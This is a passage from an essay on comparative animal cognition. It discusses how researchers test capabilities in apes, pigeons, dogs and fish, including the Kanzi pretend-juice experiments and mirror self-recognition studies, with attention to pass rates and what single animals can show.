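In one study, a child and a bonobo learned to use a keyboard of symbols from the age of three months, and researchers tested both when they were two. Over nine months, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 units of meaning to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than he produced. He could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water", so he was using word order. He had trouble with requests such as "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which required him to remember more things.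 Since he coped with some grammar, Cantlon and Piantadosi take this as a sign that his memory limited him.

Species also differ a lot in how fast they learn simple rules. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to learn to find the odd one out of three objects with 90% accuracy, and monkeys needed 3,508. Children aged three to five took 203 on average, and six-year-olds took 96. Cats and raccoons were still at chance after 4,800 trials. The objects were arbitrary, so a specialised ability for language or social life wouldn't obviously help.

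One weakness of the theory is that some animals can remember several items but still find complicated rules hard. Baboons perform above chance at remembering sequences of four locations. Chimpanzees that had practised for a year could recall five numerals flashed on a screen about as well as people could. If holding four items were enough, these animals should be able to discover patterns like ABAB. Holding enough items may well be necessary but not sufficient. Cantlon and Piantadosi define information capacity more broadly, to include passing information between systems, but they acknowledge that it is hard to measure directly and that experiments still need to test whether it causes the differences between species.

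If they are right, humans differ from apes in degree in how much information they can handle, and in kind in which rules they can learn. A researcher who measured only memory would see a gradual difference between species, while one who tested only for complex rules might see an abrupt one.

### Whether other vertebrates differ at all

In 1985 the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that non-human vertebrates don't differ in intelligence, either in degree or in kind. He called this the null hypothesis, after the assumption of no difference that researchers try to reject with a statistical test. He considered humans an exception because they have language.

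Macphail argued that species perform differently on tests for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence. The psychologist Bitterman had called these reasons "contextual variables" in 1965. A fish, for example, may do badly because it can't see the stimuli well, finds the required movement awkward, isn't hungry or doesn't care for the reward.

*Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) discusses research on matching tasks in monkeys and pigeons. Monkeys that learn to match circles with circles and lines with lines can then match colours they have never worked with, which suggests that they have learned a general rule about sameness. Early studies found little sign of such a rule in pigeons, which seemed to memorise each display as a whole and learn which side to peck.

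Then researchers varied how many times pigeons had to peck the first shape before the two choices appeared. Pigeons that pecked it once or not at all failed with new stimuli, but those that pecked it ten or twenty times did about as well with new stimuli as with old ones. The extra pecks probably made them treat the first shape as separate from the choices.

Another group of researchers required twenty pecks and found, to their surprise, that their pigeons still failed. They had trained the birds with two stimuli, while the earlier study had used three. With two stimuli there are only four possible displays to memorise. With three there are twelve, because any of the three can come first, either of the others can be the wrong choice, and the right choice can be on either side. When the researchers trained new pigeons with three stimuli, the birds applied the rule to new ones as well as monkeys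 did. (Honeybees, which Macphail's hypothesis doesn't even cover, have transferred a matching rule from one sense to another. Nobody has shown this in a non-human primate.)

Someone who had stopped after the early studies would have concluded that monkeys have a concept of sameness and pigeons lack it. The null hypothesis is so hard to refute because a species that fails might succeed under some condition that nobody has thought to try, and Macphail himself recognised that no one could list all such conditions. Colombo and Scarf reply that some reasons to discount a failure are better than others. An apparatus that stops an animal from seeing a stimulus properly is a good reason, but a slight difference in the size of the stimuli usually isn't.

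Successes can be misleading as well. In one common test, an animal learns to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. It then has to choose between B and D, which it has never seen together. It could choose B by reasoning from an ordered list, but it could also do so without reasoning. Suppose it is equally likely to treat the new pair as BC, as CD or as unfamiliar. In the first case it chooses B, and in the second it avoids D, so it chooses B again. In the third it guesses. Overall, it will choose B about 83% of the time, which is close to the score that many animals get. So two species with the same score might be doing different things, or might both be doing something much simpler than reasoning.

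Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, report on a collection of papers that revisited Macphail's question after more than three decades. Nearly all of the contributors agreed with him that animals don't differ in kind, but most rejected his claim that they don't differ in degree. Part of the disagreement arises because he allowed degree to be measured in two ways, by how fast a species learns and by how well it eventually performs. Birds and primates eventually perform equally well on several tasks, including some with numbers and tools, so final scores support Macphail's view more than learning speeds do.

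Some contributors recommended Bayesian statistics, which compare how well the results fit a difference between the species with how well they fit no difference. This would help researchers distinguish evidence that two species are alike from the inconclusive results of a study that was too small. It wouldn't remove the contextual variables, so if a test is unfair to fish, testing more fish would only make researchers more confident in the wrong conclusion.

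Colombo and Scarf take a position between Macphail and his critics. They think that vertebrates other than humans share the same basic capabilities, but that species differ in how carefully an experimenter has to arrange the conditions before a capability shows. A monkey can learn the matching rule after training with two stimuli and a single response to the first shape, while a pigeon needs three stimuli and many pecks. Pigeons can match, but under fewer conditions than monkeys, and an experimenter needs to know about this difference in breadth to predict what will happen in an untried set-up.

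### When two capabilities count as the same

The pigeon and the monkey may get the same scores from the same capability or from two different ones. Boyle thinks yes-or-no questions are worth keeping because they are about whether the capability is the same. Asking whether rats have empathy means asking whether something in rats belongs to the same natural kind as human empathy, a natural kind being a category that scientists need for their explanations.

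Whether an animal belongs to a particular kind can depend on the branch of science. Boyle's example is a population of brown-coloured bears that came from interbreeding between polar bears and brown bears and can still breed with both. A geneticist, who cares about ancestry and breeding, would count them as polar bears, but an ecologist, who cares about where an animal fits in its environment, would not. Both are right, and they have no disagreement once each understands how the other is classifying the bears.

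Which species are useful for studying empathy depends on the research question. A researcher who wants to understand disorders of human empathy needs animals in which empathy has much the same biological basis. One who is tracing how human empathy evolved will care how closely an animal is related to us. One who wants to know why empathy evolves at all may be more interested in distant species that faced similar pressures. An octopus with something like empathy would be of little use to the first two researchers but might be ideal for the third. People who ask whether octopuses have empathy, with no purpose in mind, may never agree because they haven't settled on what they are asking.

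Boyle uses this to explain why breaking a capability into components doesn't end such disputes. You have to know what a capability is before you can list its components. If episodic memory only requires remembering what, where and when, an experiment showed in 1998 that scrub-jays have it, but if it requires reliving the past, no experiment so far has shown that they do. Different purposes may also call for different lists. And people who agree on a list can still disagree about whether two species share a component. Cuttlefish show signs of simulating events in their minds, but they have no hippocampus, a part of the brain that is central to this in humans. Their mechanism therefore differs from ours at the level of neurons, though it might use the same information in the same way.

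She also thinks the yes-or-no question can teach us about humans. Psychologists have long looked for signs that animals have insight, which means suddenly solving a problem after being stuck. One researcher argued that simple learned associations could explain sudden solutions in pigeons, then used the same approach to explain how people solve a classic insight problem. Some psychologists now suspect that the human "aha!" is just a feeling that comes with solving a problem, with no special way of thinking behind it. If so, it was worth asking whether pigeons have insight, even though the main result was to cast doubt on insight in people.

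None of this conflicts with describing capabilities by degree. Members of a natural kind can vary, as Boyle says of polar bears and of people's memories. A child either has chickenpox, another of her examples, or doesn't, but the illness can be mild or severe. A school can also count how many pupils have caught it, though the count depends on knowing what chickenpox is. Researchers whose purposes lead them to count different things as empathy could report different figures for how common it is in the same rats.

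Richness is harder to keep separate from the yes-or-no question. An animal that lacks too many of the features of empathy may not have empathy at all, and Boyle accepts that some borderline cases may have no correct answer. The best description of those animals is probably a list of the features they have.

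## What a single exceptional animal can show

Young children pretend to drink from cups that they know are empty. To do this, a child has to keep the imaginary tea in mind without confusing it with what is really in the cup. Psychologists call the imagined version a *secondary representation*, and many have thought that only humans form them. Bastos and Krupenye (2026), in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, tested this on one animal, a 43-year-old male. (Bonobos and chimpanzees are our closest living relatives.)

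There were already stories about apes pretending. The review *Do Great Apes Use Iconic Gestures?* describes a chimpanzee called Viki, who grew up with humans, pulling an imaginary toy by an imaginary rope and acting as if it had caught on the furniture. It also describes the gorilla Koko pretending to drink from a doll's cup. Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* mentions a captive bonobo that "picked" and "ate" blueberries from a photograph. These stories don't establish that apes pretend, because the ape may have been imitating someone or may have taken the picture for real fruit.

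Kanzi was unusually easy to test because an experimenter could ask him questions. He had used lexigrams, symbols that stand for words, for four decades. *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls* reports that he learned them without formal training, by using them with his carers. Bastos told the radio programme Science Friday that Kanzi also understood 200 to 300 English words.

### Imaginary juice and imaginary grapes

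The experimenter first showed Kanzi two transparent bottles, one with juice and one empty, and asked him where the juice was. He pointed to the correct bottle on all 18 trials and got some juice each time. This established that he understood the question and would answer it by pointing.

In the main test, the experimenter put two empty transparent cups on the table and pretended to fill both from an empty jug. She then pretended to pour one cup back into the jug and asked, "Where's the juice?" If there had been any juice, it would have been in the other cup. *New Study Shows Humans Aren't the Only Species Capable of Imagination*, from Tomorrow's World Today, reports that Kanzi chose that cup 34 times out of 50.

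Kanzi was old and might have thought that the cups really contained juice. In a second experiment, he was therefore asked which cup he wanted, one with real juice or an empty one that the experimenter had pretended to fill. If he had believed that both contained juice, he should have chosen them about equally often, but he chose the real juice on 14 of 18 trials.

The third experiment repeated the first with grapes. After answering correctly all 18 times with a real grape, Kanzi watched the experimenter pretend to put a grape into each of two jars and then pretend to empty one. Why Evolution Is True's *Chimps engage with pretend objects* (2026) reports that he pointed to the other jar 31 times out of 45.

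| Experiment | Kanzi's choices | Chance of doing at least as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Pretend juice | Correct cup, 34 of 50 (68%) | 0.8% |
| Real or pretend juice | Real juice, 14 of 18 (78%) | 1.5% |
| Pretend grapes | Correct jar, 31 of 45 (69%) | 0.8% |

Clever Hans had picked up cues from people who knew the answer, so it matters what the experimenter knew. Bastos said that the person running the trials worked with Kanzi regularly but didn't know the hypothesis. Kanzi also got no reward on the pretend-juice trials, whichever cup he chose. The experimenter just said "OK, Kanzi" and went on to the next trial, so Kanzi couldn't learn the right answer by trial and error during the test.

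### What 34 out of 50 means

An animal that was guessing would do as well as Kanzi did with the pretend juice only about once in 130 attempts, so luck is a poor explanation of that result. Luck is a much worse explanation of both pretend experiments together, in which Kanzi was right on 65 of 95 trials. A guesser would do that well only about once in 5,000 attempts.

His true success rate is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the juice runs from about 54% to 79%, so Kanzi might have been only slightly better than chance or right nearly four times in five. The method used to calculate such an interval captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. Both calculations treat the trials as independent, and the interval also assumes that his success rate was steady. It may have varied a little, since Kanzi was elderly and answered the same question 50 times.

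A score of 68% can also make Kanzi sound more reliable than he was. Suppose he kept track of the juice on some trials and guessed on the others. He would have scored 68% by keeping track on only 36% of trials, because half of his guesses on the other 64% would have been right. With real juice and real grapes, he had made no mistakes. The biologist Antonio Osuna Mascaró, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026), thinks a score below 70% is to be expected in a task that leaves so much room for distraction. That is plausible, particularly without rewards, but the scores alone don't show whether Kanzi made mistakes because he found pretending difficult or because he found it boring.

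All of these figures are about Kanzi. If he had answered 5,000 times and got 68% right, the interval for his reliability would shrink to about 67% to 69%. Researchers would know no more about how many other bonobos could do the same, because they would still have tested only one.

### Other ways to choose the right cup

Ruling out luck doesn't show that Kanzi was imagining juice. The psychologist Juan Carlos Gómez, who calls the experiment excellent, suggests that Kanzi may have learned to point to cups with something in them. When choosing between two cups that looked empty, he may have reasoned that the one the experimenter had tipped out was certainly empty, and picked the other in case it held something he couldn't see.

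The choice between real and pretend juice doesn't exclude this explanation. An ape that thinks a cup might have a little in it will still prefer one visibly full of juice. Repeating the test with grapes made a fluke less likely, but it doesn't exclude this explanation either. The experimenter again emptied one of two containers and left the other alone, so any rule that worked for the cups would have worked for the jars.

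The biologist Daniel Povinelli, who co-wrote *Darwin's mistake*, suggests an even simpler explanation. In Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?*, he says that Kanzi may just have recognised which cup the researcher hadn't touched. He presumably means the cup she had handled less recently, since she pretended to fill both.

A test with three cups could help separate these explanations. The experimenter could pretend to fill two of the cups and then pretend to empty one of them. An ape that only avoids the emptied cup should divide its choices between the other two. An ape that chooses whichever cup the experimenter has handled least should pick the one she never touched. If the ape kept choosing the cup that still held pretend juice, neither explanation would account for its choices.

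*Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents*, another study of Kanzi, similarly used three barriers so that he couldn't find the right one just by ruling out one other. He kept track of where at least two hidden people were. This makes it more believable that he could have followed the pretend juice in his mind, although the people were real.

Some psychologists accept that Kanzi followed the game but doubt that he was pretending. Michael Tomasello told the Associated Press, in a report that The Independent ran as *Can apes play pretend?*, that he would need to see Kanzi himself pretend to pour water. Paul Harris told Live Science that it would be "a big leap" to call Kanzi's performance comparable to that of two-year-olds. Children that age routinely produce their own pretence, for instance by drinking from empty cups, as well as following other people's.

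Harris's point is about the richness of pretending, which includes both following someone else's pretence and starting one. There is some evidence that Kanzi could follow a pretence, but these experiments didn't test whether he could start one. Bastos had wanted to test that next, but Kanzi died in March 2025.

### From one bonobo to bonobos

If Gómez and Povinelli are wrong and Kanzi did keep track of imaginary juice, the experiment would be an *existence proof*, a demonstration that at least one individual can do something. It would refute the claim that no ape can represent a pretend object, even if every other bonobo failed.

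"Bonobos can represent pretend objects" might mean only that this bonobo could, that other bonobos could if they grew up as he did, or that bonobos typically can. The last two claims need evidence from other animals. The paper's abstract is worded fairly carefully. It places the capability within the potential of "at least, an enculturated ape", meaning one that has grown up immersed in human company and customs.

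Enculturation may have made an existing capability easier to see, because Kanzi could understand the question and was used to answering people. Or learning symbols may have helped to create the capability. The second possibility is plausible because chimpanzees that had learned tokens for "same" and "different" could solve problems about relations that other chimpanzees failed. If symbols only helped Kanzi to answer, a version of the task without words might reveal the same capability in ordinary bonobos, but if learning symbols created the capability, ordinary bonobos would fail even a perfect version.

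Kanzi may also have been exceptional for reasons unrelated to his upbringing. The psychologist Miquel Llorente, also writing for Science Media Centre Spain, calls him a "genius" and says that a human environment amplified his development. He thinks Kanzi shows what the species has the potential to do, not what an average bonobo does in the jungle. Kanzi's success sets a minimum for what the most capable bonobo can do, and another bonobo might do better. It doesn't show that every bonobo has the same potential.

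He is a particularly poor guide to the average because of how the researchers came to study him. When Bastos first met him, he used his symbols to ask her and a student to tickle each other, and then to chase each other. They pretended to, and he seemed to enjoy it, which gave her the idea for the experiment. He had therefore already shown an interest in pretend games, and he was one of very few animals that could understand the instructions. Choosing a subject this way is sensible for finding out whether any ape can do something, but it would be a bad way to find out how many can.

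Researchers disagree about whether other apes would succeed as Kanzi did. The primatologist Richard Wrangham expects most great apes to succeed, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Apes Play Pretend?*. The psychologist Natalie Awad Schwob, who had worked with Kanzi, wants data from more typically reared bonobos and chimpanzees before deciding whether the ability was special to him. Krupenye agrees that other apes need testing, and *Can bonobos use their imagination?* (Tamisiea, 2026) reports that he thinks a version without verbal cues is possible.

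Reports of wild apes give some support to Wrangham's view. Young female chimpanzees who have never been taught symbols sometimes carry sticks as if the sticks were infants. If this is pretence, chimpanzees can pretend without being raised by humans. But it's hard to tell whether they are pretending, and the reports don't show that a typical chimpanzee could follow imaginary juice from cup to cup.

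Bastos and Krupenye also conclude that the capability probably dates back six to nine million years, to the common ancestor of humans and bonobos. For this to be true, humans and bonobos must have inherited it from that ancestor, though most living bonobos need not have it. One bonobo raised by humans is rather weak evidence of such inheritance. If symbols created Kanzi's capability, the ancestor might have had only the potential to acquire it, in circumstances it never encountered.

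### Dogs that learn the names of toys

Dogs are a useful comparison because researchers have tested ordinary ones as well as exceptional ones. A border collie called Chaser learned the names of more than a thousand objects, so we know that a dog can do this. But her success alone doesn't show that any dog could learn at least a few names if its owner put in the time.

In 2021, Claudia Fugazza and colleagues in Budapest tested how well dogs learn the names of toys. They recruited 34 pet dogs that knew no toy names and, after a two-year worldwide search, six that already knew several. All 40 dogs then trained for three months on the names of two new toys. In the test, each dog had to choose which of two toys its owner had named. All six experienced dogs passed, but only one of the 34 beginners did. These seven dogs were also the only ones to learn at least ten new names during the three months.

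The result is a reason for caution about the claim that other bonobos could do what Kanzi did if raised as he was. The 34 beginners all had the same kind of training for three months, and 33 of them failed. That much training was evidently not enough for most of these dogs. The study doesn't show why the others succeeded. They may have been born with some advantage, or something earlier in their lives may have prepared them.

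The exceptional dogs are still worth studying because they can show how rich word learning in a dog can be, though not how common it is. Shany Dror and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that some of these dogs can learn a toy's name by overhearing their owners talk about it to someone else, as toddlers can. An experimenter could hardly study this in dogs that can't learn names at all.

### Why absence is harder to show

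A researcher can show that at least one bonobo has a capability with one bonobo and a convincing test, but to show that no bonobo has it, they would have to test every bonobo, at all times, on a task that a bonobo would fail only if it lacked the capability. Suddendorf describes this asymmetry in Scientific American's *2 Mental Abilities Separate Humans from Animals*. Nobody can test every bonobo this way, so a claim that a capability is absent always remains open to correction.

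Suddendorf doesn't think it's easy to show that an animal has a capability, either. In one experiment, five ravens picked out a stone that they could use to get a reward from a box minutes or hours later, and the researchers concluded that the birds were planning ahead. He objects that the ravens had already learned that the stone led to rewards and the other objects didn't, so they may have chosen it out of habit.

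His own laboratory tries to avoid this with children by giving each child a single trial on a new problem, so that no child has the chance to learn which object leads to a reward. A child sees a puzzle box in one room, spends 15 minutes on something else in another room, and then chooses one of several unfamiliar objects to take back. Four-year-olds tend to choose the object that will solve the puzzle, while three-year-olds choose at random. However, a single trial can't show how reliably any one child would choose the right object.

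A failure has more possible explanations than a success. The apes in the previous section failed to put a hand under both exits of a forked tube. They may not have been motivated, may not have understood the task, or may have had trouble coordinating two hands. Suddendorf adds that he and his colleague may have tested the wrong individuals. Two-year-old children also tended to cover only one exit, but nobody would infer from this that humans lack the capability.

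Failures are better evidence when the same animals pass an easier version of the task. The apes and the children first had to catch the reward from a straight tube with one exit. Both groups readily put a hand under it, so they were interested in the reward and understood where it would come out. Those that failed the harder version may still have had trouble coordinating two hands. An experimenter could check this with a task that needs both hands but involves no uncertainty.

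Kanzi's failure on one test is informative. People tend to match made-up words like "bouba" with round shapes and "kiki" with spiky ones. In *Bo-NO-bouba-kiki*, Kanzi heard words and had to choose the matching picture from two. He did well above chance with familiar English words, but with made-up words he showed no tendency to choose the shape that people would. Because both kinds of word appeared in the same task, his failure is hard to attribute to boredom or to not understanding what to do. Other great apes had also shown no such tendency in an earlier study with a different test.

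Kanzi's unusual upbringing makes this failure more informative about other bonobos than his successes are. If an ape with four decades of practice at connecting words with pictures doesn't make the match, a bonobo without that practice seems unlikely to make it in the same task. This isn't certain, because Kanzi spent his life learning words whose sounds have nothing to do with their meanings, which may have taught him to ignore how words sound.

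Repeated failures can also be evidence that a capability is uncommon. Suppose one bonobo in ten could pass a fair version of the juice test and always would. If researchers picked ten bonobos at random, all ten would fail about 35% of the time, so ten failures would prove little. Thirty bonobos would all fail only about 4% of the time, so thirty failures would be good evidence that fewer than one in ten could pass. They would be almost no evidence against a rate of one in a thousand, because at that rate all thirty would fail about 97% of the time.

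## The mirror test and its partial pass rates

Chimpanzees are the standard example of an animal that passes the mirror test, but most of the chimpanzees that have taken it failed. Their *pass rate*, the share of individuals or trials that meet a test's criterion, is about 40%. This could mean that four chimpanzees in ten recognise themselves and the rest can't. Or perhaps nearly all of them can, but most don't care about a spot of dye. Self-recognition may also come in degrees, with only the chimpanzees that have the most of it touching the dye.

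### From one animal to a species

In 1970, Gallup gave four chimpanzees ten days to get used to a mirror in front of their cages before he marked them. Animals that pass the test typically go through three stages. They first threaten the reflection or try to play with it, then make odd, repetitive movements that seem to test whether it moves when they do, and finally use it to look at parts of themselves they can't otherwise see. According to *Simian Selves*, Gallup put red dye above one eyebrow and behind one ear. The dye had no smell and didn't irritate the skin, so the chimpanzees could notice it only in the mirror.

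Gallup also marked two chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. Neither inspected its marks during half an hour in front of one, which suggests that the dye itself wasn't attracting their attention. Later experimenters added a *sham mark*, an invisible mark that they apply in the same way, to check that animals aren't responding to the feel of it. An animal passes the *mark test*, as researchers call the full procedure, if it touches or rubs the marked spot when it has a mirror and leaves the spot alone when it doesn't. (A child psychologist, Amsterdam, devised the test independently, as Ahmad and colleagues point out.)

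Researchers usually apply an individual animal's result to its whole species. The review *Conscious birds* describes the usual reasoning. If the animal reaches for the mark, researchers count its species as self-aware, and if it doesn't, they assume the species is not. The review partly attributes the test's popularity to this "clear dichotomous result". Gallup saw a "decisive difference" between chimpanzees and monkeys, which ignored the marks on their foreheads. Results like these led to the theory that self-awareness evolved once, in an ancestor of the great apes.

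Early findings suggested that the result depends on more than the species. Chimpanzees taken from their mothers soon after birth and raised in isolation showed no sign of recognising themselves. In 1981, two adult gorillas from the Houston zoo spent time looking into a mirror but never touched their marks, and other gorillas failed too. The gorillas' failures were a bigger problem for the theory, because gorillas are more closely related to humans and chimpanzees than orangutans are, and orangutans pass.

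Koko, a gorilla raised by humans and taught to communicate, passed the mirror test. Povinelli suggested that gorillas had lost self-recognition during their evolution and that Koko's intensive tutoring had brought it back. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025) prefer a simpler explanation in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*. Gorillas avoid looking one another in the face, so they don't look straight at a reflection either, and Koko had never learned this avoidance. Povinelli's explanation implies that ordinary gorillas can't recognise themselves, whereas under the simpler one they may well be able to, but the test can't show it.

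Neither explanation fits Xebo very well. Two researchers reported that he also recognised himself, but he grew up with other gorillas at Barcelona Zoo, where he presumably learned gorilla social norms and had no tutoring like Koko's.

### Results by individual

Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary put the pass rate in great apes, elephants and magpies at only about 30 to 40%. An earlier paper, *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues, 2022), gives the number of animals each species' rate is based on.

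| Species | Animals tested | Approximate pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 97 | 40% |
| Orangutan | 6 | 50% |
| Gorilla | 15 | 30% |
| Asian elephant | 3 | 30% (one animal) |
| Magpie | 5 | 40% (two animals) |
| Bottlenose dolphin | 4 | 100% |

Only the chimpanzee figure comes from a large sample, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 50%. The interval for elephants runs from about 1% to 91%, so we can infer almost nothing about how many elephants would pass from one pass in three. "30 to 40%" is also a loose summary of the great apes, since half the orangutans passed. A 30% rate among 15 gorillas means four or five passed, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 review's treatment of Koko as the exception.

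Some of these results may not be reliable. Soler and colleagues repeated the magpie experiment in 2020 and found no evidence of self-recognition. Two of five magpies had passed in the original laboratory, and the difference could be due to the birds, the procedure or how the experimenters scored a bird scratching its throat. Povinelli found no evidence of self-recognition in Asian elephants in 1989, although his elephants could use a mirror to find hidden food.

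The criterion also varies between species. Apes can touch a mark with a hand and elephants with a trunk. Dolphins can do neither, so they pass if they turn the marked part of the body towards the mirror. That may well be easier, and it could be one reason all four dolphins passed when most chimpanzees didn't.

Belugas, which are small white whales, joined the list in May 2026, when Mildener, Buchman and colleagues published *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, an analysis of videos from 2001. Four belugas at the New York Aquarium had access to a mirror for about 27 hours. Kathy and Marina hardly went near it, and Marina may have had cataracts. Natasha and her seven-year-old daughter, Maris, blew bubbles and bit them in front of the mirror, rolled over and looked at it with their mouths open. The researchers then gave these two the mark test, marking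 them with black lipstick.

Maris never passed in 15 tests. In one, she turned the marked side of her head towards the mirror, but the researchers didn't count it because no mark was visible on the video by then. Natasha took 14 tests, of which they could analyse 13, and she passed only the third. In that test, she had a mark behind her right ear and spent 220 seconds at the mirror. She had the marked area turned towards it for 85% of that time, compared with 35% before she was marked that day.

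Natasha's one pass in 13 tests may understate her ability. After the third test, she never went to the mirror while she had a mark on, so in ten of her failures she never saw the mark in the mirror. But her one pass is not very strong evidence. She already preferred looking at the mirror with her right eye, which would often have turned a mark behind her right ear towards it, and the 35% comes from only 23 seconds of video. A pass by one whale on one morning is also limited evidence that belugas in general recognise themselves in mirrors.

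### A fish that nearly always passes

The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, has a far higher pass rate than any ape. Researchers inject a dot of brown plastic just under the skin of its throat, where it looks like a parasite. Since the fish can't touch its throat, it passes by scraping its throat on a rock or the sand only when it can see the mark in a mirror.

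Three of four fish passed in the first study, in 2019. In 2022, Kohda and colleagues had new students repeat the test, and all 14 fish passed. Another ten out of ten passed in 2023, bringing the total to 27 of 28. The 2025 review gives a total of 37 of 38, a similar rate, which presumably includes fish from the group's other experiments.

Six of the 14 fish in the 2022 study also received a blue mark and a green mark, and none scraped at either. (The 2025 review describes this as five fish for each colour, but the original experiment gave both colours to the same six.) A few days later, all six scraped at a brown mark. The brown mark always came last for these six, so practice might have helped, but the other eight fish passed with brown as their first coloured mark.

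These were the same fish, so they can't have lacked self-recognition when their marks were blue and had it when their marks were brown. An experimenter who had used only blue plastic would have recorded a pass rate of zero and concluded that cleaner wrasse can't do something that nearly all of them do with a brown mark. If scraping at the brown mark does show self-recognition, every blue and green result was a *false negative*, meaning that the fish had the capability but failed the test for it.

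De Waal (2019), in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, objected that the injected mark in the first cleaner wrasse study probably hurts or itches. Rhesus monkeys fail the ordinary mark test, but monkeys with surgical implants in their heads use a mirror to groom around them. Feeling something as well as seeing it may be enough to guide an animal that wouldn't make the connection by sight alone. *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror*, as its title suggests, instead treats the monkeys' behaviour as self-recognition. De Waal also pointed out that many fish scrape themselves in a stereotyped way and that cleaner wrasse specialise in spotting parasites, so a fish might scrape itself after mistaking its reflection for another fish with a parasite.

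In the 2022 experiments, when the researchers injected the plastic deeper, the fish scraped just as often without a mirror as with one. Fish with the ordinary mark never scraped without a mirror, so that mark probably doesn't itch much. Six marked fish that could see another marked fish through glass didn't scrape at all, so seeing what looks like a parasite on a fish isn't enough to cause scraping. A faint sensation combined with the sight of a parasite in the mirror might still cause it, but this explanation is fairly strained.

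The results from fish that had never seen a mirror are harder to interpret. Gallup's two inexperienced chimpanzees ignored their marks, as expected if an animal first has to learn what a mirror does. In the 2022 study, five of nine inexperienced fish scraped within two hours. Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, repeated this with nine more and filmed them closely. Most attacked the reflection first. All then made movements that looked like tests of whether the reflection moved with them. Six scraped within two hours, always after these movements had stopped.

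Sogawa and colleagues conclude that the fish already had a sense of self and only needed to understand the mirror. A sceptic can instead conclude that scraping doesn't require self-recognition, since it happens so soon. Kohda and colleagues admitted in 2022 that data like these could support either side. The order of events slightly favours Sogawa and colleagues' interpretation, because a simple reaction to the sight of a parasite could have come at any time, including while the fish were still attacking the mirror.

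### Photographs

An animal might pass the mark test without knowing what it looks like. It could feel itself move, see the reflection move in the same way, and work out that the two are connected. This would show awareness only of a visible body. Psychologists distinguish this *public* self-awareness from *private* self-awareness, which includes awareness of one's own feelings, perceptions and goals.

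A photograph doesn't move, so an animal can't recognise itself in one by matching movements. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023) showed ten fish photographs of themselves and of strangers. Before the fish had seen a mirror, they attacked both about equally, roughly 25 times in five minutes. After passing the mark test, they attacked the photographs of strangers about 20 times and those of themselves between one and two times. The researchers also combined faces and bodies from different photographs. The fish mostly left their own face alone on a stranger's body, but attacked a stranger's face on their own body.

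This could mean only that the fish had got used to a particular face. To check, the researchers compared each fish's reactions to its own face and a neighbour's, and it attacked the neighbour more. But these fish had lived with a mirror for months and with the neighbour for only a few days, so their own faces were also more familiar.

A further test used eight fish that had never had a mark. The researchers painted a brown spot on the throat in a photograph of each fish. Six of the eight scraped their own throats after seeing their marked photograph, and none did so after seeing an unmarked photograph of themselves or a marked photograph of a familiar fish. Familiarity doesn't explain this, and neither does itching, because the fish had nothing on their throats. This is the best evidence so far that cleaner wrasse connect a picture of themselves with their own bodies, but there isn't much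 of it. The eight fish scraped 22 times in total, one fish made 14 of those scrapes, and three of the six that passed scraped only once.

Morin (2023), in *Self-awareness in fish?*, objects mainly to Kohda and colleagues' inference from these results that fish recognising a motionless picture must be using a mental image of their own face, and that this shows private self-awareness. Morin replies that the fish could be using another mechanism that nobody has thought of, and that the researchers measured scraping and attacking, not mental images. Even if the fish do have such an image, he says, it would be one tiny part of private self-awareness and wouldn't show whether they have any access to their emotions, memories or thoughts. He adds that the findings can't be generalised to wild fish, which never see mirrors or photographs of themselves.

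The objection that the mechanism is unknown is weak on its own, since one could raise it against any experiment. The objection that a mental image of one's face would establish little is much stronger, because a fish could know its own face in the way it knows its neighbour's and still have no thoughts about itself. The strength of Morin's last objection depends on what is being claimed. Wild fish may never show self-recognition, but they might still be able to learn to use a mirror if they had one, and the fish in these experiments all came from the wild.

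### De Waal's levels

De Waal thinks the test has encouraged a false division of species into those that have a self-concept and those that don't. In his gradualist model, every animal has some sense of self. A monkey has to know whether a branch will bear its weight before jumping onto it. Humans and the other great apes are at the highest level, because they explore and play with their reflections without training. Robins, which keep attacking their reflection in a window, are much lower. Species such as macaques, which fail the mark test but can use a mirror to find things, are in between.

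The model predicts that species that fail the test will differ in how well they understand mirrors, and that some of them will get closer to passing with training or with a mark they can feel. Decent evidence supports both predictions. Capuchin monkeys fail the mark test, but in one study females made about 38 times as much eye contact with their reflection as with an unfamiliar monkey, and males about 11 times as much. They may not have known they were looking at themselves, but they didn't treat the reflection as a stranger. *Roosters do not warn the bird in the mirror* also lists nutcrackers, zebra finches and pigeons among the animals that seem to have an intermediate understanding of mirrors. The monkeys with implants fit the second prediction.

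Cleaner wrasse are the main difficulty for him. In 2019, he put them at about the level of monkeys, on the grounds that they needed a mark they could feel. Later experiments, particularly the one with marks on photographs, make that harder to maintain. If the fish are responding to sight alone, his reasons for placing apes above monkeys would also place the fish above monkeys, and above most other mammals and birds. He could reply that scraping at a parasite is a much poorer performance than using the reflection in a pair of sunglasses to examine the inside of one's mouth, which he has seen chimpanzees do. The chimpanzees' behavior does seem richer to me, but that makes passing the mark test a poor guide to an animal's level.

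De Waal's levels also apply to whole species. He puts chimpanzees at the top even though most of them fail the test, so his model doesn't explain why one chimpanzee touches the mark and another doesn't. Someone could extend the model by saying that the chimpanzees that fail are less self-aware, but they would need a measure other than the pass rate on which those chimpanzees also do worse.

### Animals that could pass but don't

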